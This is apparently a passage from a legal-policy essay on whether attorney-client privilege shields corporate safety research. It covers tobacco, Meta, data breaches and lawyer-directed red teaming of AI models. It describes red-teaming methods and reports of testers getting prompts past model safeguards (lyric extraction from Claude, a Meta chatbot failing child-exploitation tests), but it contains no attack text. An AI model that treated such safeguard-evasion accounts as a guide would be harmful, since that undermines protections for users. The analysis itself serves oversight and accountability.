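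Privilege can still protect some work done before release. In a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected a consultant's pre-breach exchanges with counsel because counsel had hired the consultant solely to help analyse whether the company met a payment-card security standard. The *Premera* court said that a draft report sent to a lawyer for legal advice would be privileged, and that a lawyer could use facts from the audits in a separate, protected document written for litigation. By analogy, if a developer's lawyer hired an expert to help judge whether the company was complying with an AI statute, a court might well protect their exchanges, but the engineers' own test results would remain open to discovery.

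Most interviewees thought the danger that companies would stop pre-breach security testing if they could not keep the results private was mostly theoretical, because the benefit of finding weaknesses outweighed the risk that the results would surface in court. Some lawyers disagreed. Lawyers did, however, interfere with the wording of reports. They objected to red "high-risk" labels and removed language they considered dramatic. One told an investigator to leave an alarming assessment in draft, and another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. If AI developers' lawyers behave in the same way, outside reviewers would have more reason to worry about softened descriptions of test results than about missing tests.

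In *Capital One* the court noted that plaintiffs could obtain event logs and network diagrams, so their own experts could reconstruct the breach without Mandiant's report. An AI developer's position is also weaker because a deleted model leaves plaintiffs' experts without comparable evidence. The exception for substantial need could therefore matter more in AI cases.

The breach rulings apply most directly to what a developer does after something has gone wrong, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Lawsuits are then a realistic prospect, and the company can commission one investigation for its lawyers and another for its engineers, though it would have to pay for both. Target ran its unprivileged investigation because the card brands had the power to demand one. Unless an outsider had similar power over an AI developer, the developer would produce an unprivileged account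 of its own failure only if it chose to.

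## Tobacco and Meta: research shaped by company lawyers

Lawyers for the American tobacco industry helped choose which research took place, which gave them more power than breach lawyers, who mostly influence how investigators write up something that has already happened. In 1954 the cigarette makers founded a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised the public that it would pay for independent research on smoking and health. Scientists on an advisory board awarded its ordinary grants, but the industry's lawyers picked a second group of studies, known as "special projects", looking for evidence and expert witnesses that might help in court. When smokers sued, the companies claimed privilege for the special-project files because lawyers had been in charge.

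The plaintiff in a New Jersey lawsuit, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, challenged that claim for about 1,500 documents. A court-appointed special master reviewed them and sided with the companies. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin read a selection himself and disagreed. He wrote in his opinion, which PBS has reproduced, that the industry had intentionally used attorney-client privilege to shield potentially adverse results under the special-projects label. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al*, the Third Circuit reversed him. It objected that he had gone beyond the evidence in the record, and it removed him from the case. Nobody can rely on his opinion as precedent.

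The findings were stronger in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal government's racketeering case against the main cigarette makers, which went to a full trial. Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, and that their lawyers had played a central part. She found that the lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted papers to protect the industry, and made baseless claims of privilege. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

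Many of those claims failed when challenged. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* consists of documents that the companies first withheld from the government in that case. The companies dropped their claims over many of them after the government objected, and the court rejected others. An outside reviewer who is told that a file is privileged has only the company's view, and a reviewer who is not in a lawsuit cannot ask a judge to decide.

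In *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, Imwinkelried and McCall criticise the special master in the state of Minnesota's separate tobacco suit for relying only on the traditional rules of privilege. They think this neglected the public interest in product-safety research. Those rules concern dealings between client and lawyer, and a judge can apply them without asking whether anyone needs the research to stay safe.

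### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not cover legal advice that a client seeks in order to further a crime or fraud. This rule, which Sarokin had used, is called the crime-fraud exception. The exception does not cover advice about a crime the client has already finished, since people need lawyers to defend them. It depends on the client's intent, so it can apply even if the lawyer is innocent.

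A party seeking the documents does not have to prove the crime itself, but courts disagree about how much it must show. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2005), the Department of Justice defended a low standard, under which a judge needs a reasonable basis to believe that the client used the lawyer's services to foster a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia's local courts require probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to believe the same thing. In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. A judge may read the disputed documents privately before deciding.

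### Four documents from Meta

In October 2023 the District of Columbia used its consumer protection law to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. Meta began handing over documents the next January. The District's lawyers noticed that four of them seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta, which claimed they were privileged and demanded them back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court to rule that Meta could not withhold them. She agreed in October 2025, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

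The documents were messages between Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. By then a federal court in California was handling a large group of lawsuits about teenagers' mental health. Williams wrote that in two of the documents researchers passed on counsel's advice to remove portions of research showing that Meta knew about teenage users' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third was about counsel's efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of the risk it posed in lawsuits. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation researchers planned to give executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that counsel had used the words "remove," "block," "limit" and "update."

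Williams rejected the District's other arguments, including its claim that Meta had waived privilege when its president of global affairs told an interviewer in 2021 that the company did not commission research and then brush it under the carpet. She held that a general public statement does not waive privilege unless it reveals a particular communication with a lawyer or the company makes it to gain an advantage in litigation. She reached the same conclusion about researchers' general testimony on lawyers' involvement in research. On this reasoning, an AI developer could say publicly that it never suppresses safety findings and still keep its lawyers' advice about those findings private.

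Williams assumed that the messages were privileged and applied the crime-fraud exception, which courts in the District extend to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability while related lawsuits were under way, and she thought that this was such misconduct.

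The judge stated in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had in fact acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that the exchanges were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

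### Other judges read the same messages

Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within ten days, two California courts had ruled that Meta could keep the same four documents privileged.

The federal court there treated the question as one of spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The court agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence would lose its privilege, but found that nobody had destroyed anything. The first two documents concerned the wording of a proposal for a study called MYST, and one researcher had written that the wording "ultimately" stayed the same. The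 lawyers' suggestions changed the slides in the fourth document, but Meta still had the earlier versions, and the court ordered the company to produce them, which would let the plaintiffs compare the drafts. The court added that if the earlier versions turned out not to exist, its ruling would lose a basic premise.

The two judges described the same messages very differently. According to the federal court, the first two documents concerned language in a plan for research that had not yet produced any results, whereas Williams's order could give the impression that lawyers had removed results from finished research. The federal court's account of those two documents is probably more reliable because it had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. However, the federal court also applied different law with a higher standard of proof.

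The Los Angeles court that handles California's state lawsuits went further in Meta's favour. Business groups quote the court in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) as saying that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on "the direction of a client's future research activities", how to characterise the research and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may tell a jury what the company studied and what it did not, but they may not see the legal advice behind those choices.

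The Chamber and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, filed that brief to ask the District's highest court to overturn Williams's ruling. They argued that all legal advice on reducing risk makes it harder for somebody to win a lawsuit, so a test based on "obfuscating" liability could remove privilege from ordinary legal work. Their example was that lawyers routinely tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. The groups represent companies that would benefit from strong privilege, but they are right that Williams's test has no clear limit. Their example is less persuasive for the advice she described, because a researcher is qualified to write about teenagers' vulnerability, while an engineer who writes "negligence" is guessing about the law.

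In July 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court. Granting it would have required a record that "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court left her order in place without deciding whether she was right. The next month Meta settled the District's lawsuit as part of a multistate agreement, so an ordinary appeal now looks unlikely.

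Meanwhile, state attorneys general had tried again in the federal case to overcome Meta's privilege claims. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused to lift the privilege from an employee's exchanges with in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck. But he ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the slides, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

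The California rulings offer AI developers a workable arrangement for reports that already exist. Lawyers can comment privately on a draft safety finding as long as the company saves every version, and a plaintiff can compare the drafts to see what changed. But the arrangement does nothing about a test that lawyers persuade a company not to run, because there are no drafts to compare and the conversation that stopped the test stays privileged. Kessler's findings in the tobacco case covered this kind of steering, but she reached them after years of litigation over a proven fraud.

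### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*.

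Lawyers in both trials tried to show that Meta knew young children used its products and had designed them in ways that exposed those children to harm, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public, and a company's own research can show that it knew a reassuring statement was false. In California, a jury can award punitive damages only with proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so evidence of what the company knew matters most to the punitive half of the award.

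TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that witnesses in the Los Angeles trial had been asked about the results of the MYST study, which suggested that parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use of social media. The study therefore appears to have gone ahead despite Meta's lawyers' concerns about its wording, and to have been presented to the jury as evidence against the company.

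Neither jury explained which evidence had persuaded it, and nobody can say what either would have awarded without the internal research. The size of the New Mexico penalty does not measure how damning the documents were, because the dispute over the amount was largely about how many users to count. *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (Prokop, 2026) reports that jurors applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to 37,500 users on each of two counts. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users.

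Both verdicts remain open to challenge. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, writing that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of content (quoted in Telegraph India's *US judge denies Meta, YouTube bid for new trial*). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube said it would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from such claims because this federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeals court could reverse on that ground without addressing internal research.

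Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August the judge there added $567 million to address harm to children and ordered protective measures. A separate New Mexico lawsuit over privacy and content moderation on Facebook led to a $25 billion order in October, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

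### A chatbot that Meta did not release

New Mexico's lawyers also used a test that closely resembles an AI developer's safety finding. Axios reported in February 2026 that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, had testified about the results of Meta's own red teaming of a chatbot. In test conversations about child sexual exploitation, the chatbot failed 66.8% of the time, often reported as 67%. Meta replied that it had not launched the product, because of the problems its testers had found.

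The percentage is the failure rate under attack in one category of test, not the share of ordinary conversations that would go wrong. The public learned it from a witness's account of company results, and the jury made no separate finding about it.

By Meta's account, it acted as a careful developer should: it tested the chatbot, found a serious fault and did not release the product. Its opponents showed the result to a jury anyway. A defence lawyer could fairly tell an AI developer that even a test with a good outcome can cause trouble in court, particularly if the company has similar products on the market and a plaintiff argues that the test should have alerted it to faults in those. Meta could answer, though, that its decision not to release the product was evidence of care.

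### Whether verdicts teach companies not to look

It seems to follow that a company in Meta's position should have done less research. If Meta had not studied teenagers or run adversarial tests on its own chatbot, its opponents would have had less to show a jury. There is evidence that Meta did hold back some research, but it comes from testimony, allegations and individual documents, and all of it predates the verdicts.

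The four disputed documents are the best of this evidence because employees wrote them at the time and had no reason to expect outsiders to read them. The third, which describes lawyers trying to block or redesign a study because of lawsuits, is good evidence of motive, but four documents cannot show how often this happened.

School districts suing Meta allege in their *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the company stopped a research project called Mercury in 2020 after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta has said that it ended the project because the method was flawed, and both explanations could be true.

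Former employees have made similar accusations. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that several had told Congress that lawyers screened and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta answered that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. That figure is the closest thing to a measurement in the dispute, but outsiders can learn little from it without knowing how many studies researchers proposed or how many Meta approved in earlier years. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in August 2026 that Meta had consistently put profit first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). This is an informed insider's opinion of the company's priorities, but it is little evidence of how much research Meta cut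 or why.

The verdicts of March 2026 came too late to have caused the decisions Meta made between 2020 and 2023. Fear of future lawsuits might have caused them, but so might fear of bad press. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published leaked research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and a company that fears such coverage has reason to cut research even if nobody can sue it. To separate the two causes, somebody would need to count the studies that comparable companies started and stopped before and after the verdicts, and no such count has appeared.

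Most people in the breach interviews thought companies were unlikely to stop testing their security for fear of lawsuits. They may be right, because a company protects itself by fixing the flaws it finds. The same may not hold for social media companies studying harm to users, since a company that finds its product harms teenagers may have to make it less absorbing, and so less profitable. AI developers do both kinds of testing. They would probably keep measuring what new models can do whatever the courts did, because they sell capability. A long study of whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier would be easier to drop.

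Courts and regulators can also take away a company's choice of whether to study its products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories about $17 billion, and a federal judge approved the deal the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Meta must add time limits and other protections for young users. An independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether these protections work (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*), so Meta can no longer avoid learning about them by declining to study them.

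### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show when a company would rather not know about a hazard. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of having a hidden hazard that would do $100 million of damage. If the company never looked for it, the victims have a 30% chance of winning in court. If the company knew and did nothing, the victims' chance rises to 60% and the court doubles the damages. A study costs $1 million and always finds the hazard if it exists. A repair removes the harm completely.

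| What the company does | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 20% × 30% × 100 | $6 million |
| Studies, and repairs any hazard for $10 million | 1 + 20% × 10 | $3 million |
| Studies, and repairs any hazard for $40 million | 1 + 20% × 40 | $9 million |
| Studies, and leaves any hazard alone | 1 + 20% × 60% × 200 | $25 million |
| Studies, leaves any hazard alone, and privilege hides the study | 1 + 20% × 30% × 100 | $7 million |
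| Never looks, and failure to test raises the victims' chance to 50% | 20% × 50% × 100 | $10 million |

If the repair is cheap, the company should investigate, because it then expects to pay $3 million instead of $6 million, and it does not need privilege. If the repair costs $40 million, investigating and repairing has an expected cost of $9 million, so the company expects to save $3 million by staying ignorant. The public is worse off, because that $9 million would have prevented an expected $20 million of harm.

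The company is better off not studying the hazard because victims so rarely win against a company that never looked. Never looking costs it $6 million, compared with $9 million for repairing the hazard. The heavy penalty for knowing and doing nothing doesn't explain this choice, since the company could avoid the penalty by making the repair. If a court stopped doubling the damages, studying the hazard and leaving it alone would cost $13 million, still more than either alternative.

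Privilege does not solve this problem either. A hidden study with no repair costs $7 million, still $1 million more than no study. If the study were also worth $2 million to the company in other ways, such as for planning its next product, privilege would be enough to make the company run it. But the company would still leave the hazard in place, since hiding it costs less than the $40 million repair. In this case, privilege would lead to more research without making anybody safer.

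A duty to test works better. If failure to test raises the victims' chance of winning to 50%, ignorance costs the company $10 million, so it does better to test and repair for $9 million. But the duty can fail if the company is allowed to keep the results private. A company that could prove it had tested without revealing the results might keep the victims' chance at 30% and pay only $7 million. The law would have to give credit for testing only to companies that disclose the results. Judges already take a similar approach when they refuse to let a party use privilege as both a sword and a shield, relying on part of a privileged matter while hiding the rest.

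Secrecy may also fail, as the tobacco companies discovered. If a hidden study is exposed, the company's expected cost rises from $7 million to $25 million. With these numbers, the $40 million repair is the cheaper choice if the chance of exposure is more than one in nine. A ruling like Williams's could therefore influence companies that never face the crime-fraud exception, by making their lawyers less sure that a study will stay secret.

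The example assumes that studies are accurate and repairs work, but real studies miss hazards and raise false alarms, and repairs often work only in part. It also leaves out what customers, employees and regulators might do on learning of the hazard, and whether insurance would cover the company's losses. A Delaware court ruled in March 2026 that Meta's insurers did not have to cover its losses in the social media cases. Finally, the example assumes that the company can pay. If an AI model helped somebody cause a disaster costing more than the developer was worth, bankruptcy would cap what the developer lost. The threat of a lawsuit would then give the developer too little reason to look for hazards, even if victims were certain to win.

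## AI red teaming directed by lawyers

Lawyers for Meta and the tobacco companies influenced research by scientists. Some law firms offer to test AI systems themselves, or to hire and direct the testers.

Red teaming began during the Cold War, when military planners had a team play the enemy to expose weaknesses in their own strategy. Cybersecurity specialists later used the method on computer networks, and AI developers now use it on models, mainly to test their safeguards. Capability evaluations test what a model could do for a user who got past the safeguards, such as whether it could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The same legal advice could apply to red teaming and capability evaluations, since both produce safety findings that a plaintiff might want.

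*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the law firm DLA Piper tests AI systems for legal risk. Its lawyers first list the areas of law relevant to a product. A shopping assistant, for example, raises questions about consumer protection and product liability but few about insurance. The lawyers then write prompts to provoke answers that could create liability in each area, rephrasing their questions as they would with an evasive witness. They score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and explain the score in writing. An AI tool turns the successful prompts into thousands of variations, and a model trained on the lawyers' scores grades the answers. The lawyers check a sample of the grades, and the riskiest answers go to the companies that build or deploy the system so they can add safeguards.

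Blair and colleagues do not discuss privilege. They promote testing by an outside firm as a third-party evaluation that can build trust, and they quote Anthropic, which wrote in 2024 that testing under its own policy was insufficient because it relied on decisions by single companies. A law firm's test does little to address that concern if the client decides who sees the results.

### What a reviewer loses at each step

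Eichen and colleagues explain how to keep red-teaming results privileged. In 2024 they judged that privilege would probably cover red teaming that a lawyer directs to advise on legal compliance, provided the company handles the results properly, but they did not guarantee it.

Their method begins by dividing the work between two teams, as Target did after its data breach. One team tests the model for business reasons, and the other looks only for legal risks. If the company hires outsiders, the teams come from different vendors. An outside reviewer misses little if the business team runs every dangerous-capability assessment. But the company decides which team runs each test, and a reviewer who receives the business team's results may not know that the legal team's results exist.

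In lawyer-directed red teaming, outside counsel either performs the tests or hires and directs the testers. A reviewer then needs the lawyers' permission to ask the testers how hard they tried or what they would have done with another month. Breach investigators have described how answers change when they pass through counsel.

The testers' engagement letter should state that their purpose is to help a lawyer give legal advice, and their reports should tie each finding to a legal consequence. This affects what the reports contain. If a model gave partly correct instructions for growing a virus, a biosecurity expert would ask which steps were right and whether a novice could have found them elsewhere. But a report written for lawyers might concentrate on whether the company could face a negligence claim. DLA Piper's scale has a similar limitation, since an alarming answer could score low if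 no law clearly covers it. Blair and colleagues accept that legal categories need not replace other ways of classifying harm.

Eichen and colleagues would also limit the report to as few employees as possible, track every copy and forbid recipients from sharing it. This leaves the reviewer with fewer employees to interview who have seen the results.

When a company discloses something about its testing to outsiders, the lawyers advise it to leave out specific findings, results and conclusions. The reviewer then learns little more than that testing took place. If a court has to decide whether a partial disclosure exposes the rest, the lawyers expect it to consider whether the company sought a tactical advantage, whether it revealed only favourable information, and how much detail it gave. Saying nothing is the simplest way to satisfy the court, but the second consideration also favours including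 bad results, because a summary that includes them is less misleading than a flattering one and gives the court less reason to order the company to produce everything else.

Eichen and colleagues acknowledge that privilege is harder to claim for general performance tests that aren't tied to a particular law, and that routinely adding lawyers to such tests can weaken the claim. Their examples of good candidates are tests for copyright infringement and hiring discrimination, where a lawyer has to judge whether an output breaks the law. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen requires a biologist's judgment instead.

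### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Since 2024, courts have ruled on several disputes over AI tests. Most of these disputes were about tests that a developer's opponents ran to gather evidence against it.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors accused OpenAI of infringing their copyrights. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing, and the authors handed over the prompts and outputs on which their complaint relied. OpenAI wanted the rest, including the account settings and the tests that had not supported the authors' claims, and argued that they had produced only "cherry-picked results", as Bloomberg Law reported. In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman agreed with OpenAI. He treated the material as fact work product, the less protected kind, and held that the authors had waived protection by putting so many of their results in the complaint. The authors had argued that OpenAI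 could run its own tests, but according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), Illman thought OpenAI could not replicate theirs without the exact settings and prompts.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him that August. She reasoned that because the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts revealed their thinking about how to interrogate ChatGPT. She classed the prompts as opinion work product, which courts almost never order anyone to produce. National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2026) explains that the authors had waived protection only for the tests they relied on.

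In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay*, which at first helped the music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The publishers had produced about 4,659 prompts to Anthropic's model, Claude, with its answers. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successful prompts would mean little if they had taken hundreds of failed attempts. Van Keulen rejected the request as too broad in May 2025 but let Anthropic submit a narrower one.

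By December the publishers had revealed more of their plans for trial. Their investigator and other witnesses would testify that, even after Anthropic added safeguards, they could still extract lyrics with prompts that anyone could write. Van Keulen decided that Anthropic could not cross-examine these witnesses properly without seeing their failed attempts. She ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output the witnesses had used after the lawsuit began. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) notes that the order included prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to the witnesses.

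The lawyers' own prompts and the prompts from before the lawsuit stayed protected, but the publishers had to give statistics on all their testing, including how often Claude's safeguards had worked. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), the judge reasoned that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator. Fifty successful attacks suggest a very weak safeguard if there were 100 attempts, but a much stronger one if there were 50,000.

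In a third dispute, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted every log from ChatExplorer, a tool through which New York Times employees use OpenAI's models at work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied the request that September in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025). She found the staff's use of the models irrelevant because the newspaper's copyright case depended on what the defendants had done with its articles. OpenAI also hoped to find failed attempts to make a model reproduce articles, but Wang saw no reason to expect them in an ordinary office tool. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) adds that the newspaper would have had to review tens of thousands of entries for privilege. The order did not decide whether such logs are privileged.

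These rulings would give a developer limited help. In *Tremblay* and *Concord* the prompts counted as work product because lawyers wrote them for a lawsuit, whereas engineers who test a model before release are usually helping to decide whether to release it. A developer could cite *Tremblay* if its lawyers wrote prompts for an actual dispute. The plaintiff would then struggle to obtain those prompts, even if nobody else could repeat the tests, because the exception for substantial need rarely reaches opinion work product. None of these rulings decided whether the same protection covers prompts that software generates from a lawyer's example, as in DLA Piper's automated step. That question is harder because such prompts reveal less of the lawyer's thinking.

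Wang's order might help a developer resist a demand for every transcript from a huge automated test. It would not help much in withholding the test's results, which are plainly relevant if the plaintiff claims the model was dangerous.

*Concord* creates a different risk for developers. If a developer's witness tells a jury that the safeguards blocked nearly every attack in testing, the plaintiff could use van Keulen's reasoning to demand disclosure of the attacks that got through. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking,’* advise companies to decide at the start whether they will ever use their AI tests as evidence. This advice is hard for a developer to follow because proof of careful testing may be its best defence after a disaster, and it cannot use that proof while keeping the tests privileged.

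OpenAI and Anthropic both argued in these cases that nobody can judge a test from selected successes. Both had a legal interest in making this argument, but it is sound, and an outside reviewer could use it when asking either company for full results.

### Rulings on companies' own tests

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer's red-team report on dangerous capabilities is privileged. Two rulings on other tests address similar questions but support opposite answers.

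The first involves OpenAI, a frontier developer, meaning one of the companies that build the most capable models. In the same group of copyright cases that produced Wang's order, the plaintiffs asked for a spreadsheet in which OpenAI employees had described and evaluated prompts and ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI claimed privilege, saying the employees had made it at the direction of in-house counsel to help with copyright compliance, according to Mondaq. The court rejected the claim in 2025, finding that the spreadsheet was a business document despite the apparent involvement of lawyers.

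The second ruling favored Workday, a software company. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and got none of them. He alleges that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He and the other plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results of Workday's own bias tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who sits in the same California federal court as van Keulen, held that all three were privileged. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that a district judge left her decision in place in June, calling it "well-reasoned".

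Beeler relied on three facts supported by a sworn declaration from Workday's in-house counsel: the company's lawyers had selected the test data, the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had never submitted the data to a regulator. She found that this was "more than mere direction" by lawyers. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the material for legal advice. Beeler followed an earlier Georgia ruling that raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking.

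The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler answered that mentioning the "mere existence" of tests outside court was not enough to waive it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also rejected an argument that Workday had lost the privilege by giving some test data to an outside auditor. Workday would put the privilege at risk if it argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased, but it had not done so.

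Favro's *AI Governance* attributes the different outcomes to what the lawyers did. At OpenAI their role was incidental or absent, while at Workday they guided the tests and chose the data. This explanation fits the facts, and it also suggests that a company can strengthen its privilege claim by giving lawyers more control over a test, even if this doesn't make the results more useful.

Beeler's reasoning is most convincing for the choice of data and least convincing for the results. A lawyer's decision to compare two groups of applicants may reveal a legal theory, but whether the tool scored one group lower is a fact about the product. Under *Upjohn*, plaintiffs can still seek such facts elsewhere, though that proved difficult here. Some customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, but Beeler then declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal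 right to obtain it on demand.

Neither ruling binds other courts, and discrimination tests are unusually close to legal advice. Even so, law firms that defend companies are treating *Mobley* as a model. Houston Harbaugh calls it a "roadmap" and advises clients to have lawyers choose the inputs and define the method from the first day.

### Evaluations that a developer must run before release

Suppose a developer's published policy says it will not release a model until it has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A claim of privilege over the results would probably fail the primary-purpose test, as it would for any report that managers need before a release. The policy weakens the claim further because it commits the company to running the tests even if it never asks for legal advice.

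A statute that requires the evaluation does not by itself give it the purpose of getting legal advice. The law requires companies to take many measurements, such as emissions from a car, and an engineer who takes one is not asking for legal advice. Houston Harbaugh makes the related point that rules pushing employers towards routine bias audits in hiring make it easier for a plaintiff to call the audits ordinary business. If the developer must also send the results to a regulator, it loses one of the three facts on which Workday won. Houston Harbaugh cites a Ninth Circuit tax case, *United States v. Richey* (2011), for the rule that material prepared for submission to an agency is not privileged.

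The developer's best precedent is a D.C. Circuit decision that upheld KBR's privilege under the court's broader test, even though Defense Department rules required the company to investigate suspected wrongdoing. A developer could similarly argue that it ran a required evaluation partly to learn whether a release would be lawful. The comparison is imperfect because KBR was investigating alleged misconduct by its own people, while an evaluation measures a product.

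The table gives predictions, inferred from the cases above, for five versions of such an evaluation. No court has ruled on any of these versions.

| Material | Primary-purpose test | D.C. Circuit's broader test |
|---|---|---|
| Results of an evaluation that company policy requires before release | Not privileged | Probably not privileged |
| Results that a statute requires the company to send to a regulator | Not privileged | Probably not privileged, because the company made them to hand over |
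| Results of an evaluation that a statute requires and counsel designs, which the company may keep to itself | Probably not privileged | Unsettled |
| An extra test that counsel designs to learn whether a release would break a particular law | Probably privileged under the reasoning in *Mobley*, though the results are less certain than counsel's choices | Probably privileged |
| Counsel's memo on what the results mean legally | Privileged | Privileged |

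### Whether privilege should cover them

The best argument for privilege is the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Upjohn*. A company that suspects its model breaks a law might prefer not to test it if opponents in a lawsuit could obtain the results. If privilege makes the company willing to run the test, the public may benefit even without seeing the results, because the company can fix the problem.

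That argument is persuasive for an optional test of a specific legal question, but it is much weaker when the developer has to run the test anyway, either because it has committed to evaluating every model or because the law requires it to.

Defenders of privilege could answer that a company forced to test can still test badly. It might use weak prompts, stop early or write vague reports, and protection from plaintiffs might persuade it to try harder. The breach interviews partly support this argument, since lawyers who feared lawsuits softened the wording of security reports. But privilege would hide careless and thorough evaluations alike, so outsiders couldn't tell which kind the developer had run.

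The case against privilege is therefore stronger for biological and cyber evaluations that must happen before release. These tests answer technical questions, the company needs the answers for reasons unrelated to legal advice, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. Counsel's advice about the results deserves protection, and the company can keep it in a separate memo.

### Whether frontier developers use the method

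The public evidence consists mostly of lawyers' advice. Blair and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that DLA Piper had used its method, or was using it, on tools in development at four global brands, three of them among the 50 largest American companies by revenue. They did not name the brands, and nothing in the paper suggests that the work included biological or cyber evaluations of a frontier model. Workday used a method much like the one Eichen and colleagues recommend, but it sells business software.

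OpenAI's spreadsheet is the closest thing to direct evidence of lawyers directing AI red teaming. OpenAI claimed in court that its lawyers had directed an evaluation of its model's outputs. The evaluation was about copyright, and the court did not accept that the lawyers' role made it privileged.

This lack of evidence does not show that frontier developers avoid the method, because privileged tests are meant to be confidential. A reviewer can still ask whether the company is withholding results from any tests of the model that its lawyers commissioned. In *Mobley*, Beeler held that Workday could mention its tests in public without waiving privilege over the results, which gives developers some reassurance about answering.

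## Lawsuits that demand AI developers' internal records

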